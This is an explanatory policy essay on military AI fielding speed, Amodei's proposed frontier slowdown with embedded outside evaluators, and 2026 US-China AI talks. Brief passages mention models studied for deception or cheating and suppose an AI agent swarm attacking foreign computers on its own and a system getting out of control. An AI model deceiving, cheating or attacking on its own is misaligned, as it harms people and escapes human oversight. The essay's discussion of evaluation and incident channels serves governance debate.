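Soldiers and procurement officials make a strong case that restraint can reduce security, because delays in fielding equipment can get troops killed. In February 2005, Marines in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 armoured vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, which were killing more Americans than anything else. The request stalled for well over a year. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the vehicles the Pentagon's top purchasing priority in 2007, and thousands arrived within about a year. Franz Gayl, a civilian adviser to the Marine Corps, concluded in 2008 that buying them sooner could have prevented hundreds of deaths and injuries.

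Gayl may have overestimated the number. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan later found that moderately armoured vehicles saved many lives, but that replacing them with the heaviest type saved few more. The delay also came mainly from officials who preferred other projects, rather than from a law or a court. Even so, a process that is harmless in peacetime can lead to deaths in war.

The right amount of testing depends on how many people will die because of the delay. Suppose a new AI system would save ten soldiers' lives a month in wartime, and there is a one in ten chance that it has a hidden fault that would kill 200 people. Delaying it for three months of testing would lead to 30 deaths and prevent 20 on average, so fielding it at once is better. In peacetime the same delay would cause no deaths, so the test is clearly worth doing.

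This reasoning supports Ukraine's two-week approvals better than it supports Hegseth's instruction to worry more about slowness than about "imperfect alignment". He gave that instruction seven weeks before the war with Iran. American rules already allow for emergencies, since the deputy secretary can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon.

AI makes the calculation less certain because every copy of a model has the same faults. A badly made vehicle endangers its crew, but a flaw in a model that runs thousands of drones could disable all of them on the same day. An enemy that discovered the flaw could wait for the worst moment to use it.

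### A slowdown that keeps the lead

In September 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk, said within days of one another that AI development needed to slow down. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity, according to ABC News.

Amodei's September essay gives the most detailed plan, which he calls "pacing the frontier". Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little point in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cheating.

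He proposes three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts such as METR get continuing access to each company, much like employees. They have offices, badges and laptops, check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow.
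2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Antitrust law makes some of this difficult without government help.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei thinks the easiest global agreement to reach would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He expects it to be harder to agree on testing models for cyber and biological risks before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. He compares such a limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction but left each side able to deter the other. He says slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little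 strategic advantage".

#### Does the arithmetic work?

Whether a slowdown preserves the lead depends on how the other side's pace changes. Suppose American models start seven months ahead and a slowdown lasts one year. The table measures progress in months at the pace before the slowdown.

| Who slows down | American progress | Chinese progress | American lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 12 | 7 |
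| Americans to half pace | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| Americans to half pace, Chinese to three quarters | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Both to half pace | 6 | 6 | 7 |

If American developers slowed down and Chinese developers did not, the Americans would lose most of their lead. A shortage of chips and of new American models to distil might slow Chinese developers too, but the lead would stay the same only if they slowed as much as the Americans, and nothing suggests that they would.

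A slowdown on both sides has a surprising effect. China would still be behind by seven months of progress at the old pace, but at half speed it would need 14 months to cover that distance. American forces would have twice as long to field each model before China had an equal one. In the previous section's comparison of general models for non-combat use, with delays of nine months and two, the fielded lead would rise from zero to

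14 + 2 − 9 = 7 months.

A slowdown that both sides observed could help the country that is better at inventing AI than at fielding it. This supports Amodei's claim about strategic advantage, but it also gives Beijing a reason to refuse a slowdown.

### Objections from both capitals

Trump rejected a slowdown within days, and ABC News reported that the White House didn't want to lose its edge over China. His administration sees the lead as the safety measure. In November, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using was for American companies to stay ahead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A better model helps defenders find flaws first, but it does nothing to stop an American system from getting out of control.

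Money is another obstacle. Anthropic and OpenAI had both been preparing to go public, and investors pay for growth. OpenAI postponed its offering until after 2026 while it worked on safety, so the talk of a slowdown had at least some cost for one company. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment that autumn showed that outside checks also have limits.

Beijing called Amodei's plan a Cold War script. Under his plan, democracies would agree among themselves first, and his company was also asking Washington to tighten controls on chips for China. Chinese leaders could reasonably see this as a request that China accept second place.

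China's government doesn't reject limits on AI in general. On 23 October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Such statements are easy to make, and Wang proposed no inspections, but they suggest that Beijing would rather help write the rules than receive them from a group of democracies.

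### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi had already agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued such talks would show Washington China's advances and weaknesses. That knowledge would be useful to US intelligence, but it can also raise the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

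US and Chinese officials held the first session of their AI dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, but reports no major breakthroughs from the summit.

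The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence", while China's official text announced an "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun.

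An incident channel could be more valuable than it sounds. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked Chinese computers on its own, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered the attack. A call could prevent retaliation if Beijing took it and believed the explanation. But Beijing might not take the call. China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

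Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on overseas data centres took effect. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which he considered a major achievement of the trip. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains Xi's general remark about human control but no agreement on military AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither side had explained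 how the agreement would work.

Taken literally, Bessent's version of the promise would change very little. American commanders already approved the strikes in Iran, and a single drone choosing its own target hardly counts as a "major military operation". Neither government could check whether a human had made a decision or had just approved a machine's choice in two seconds. The promise resembles Joe Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

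Governments can keep such promises without much verification because they have little reason to break them, since no leader wants a machine to start a war without human approval. A limit on the speed of AI research would be much harder to keep, because a government that secretly broke it could gain months on its rival. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue, according to AsiaOne.
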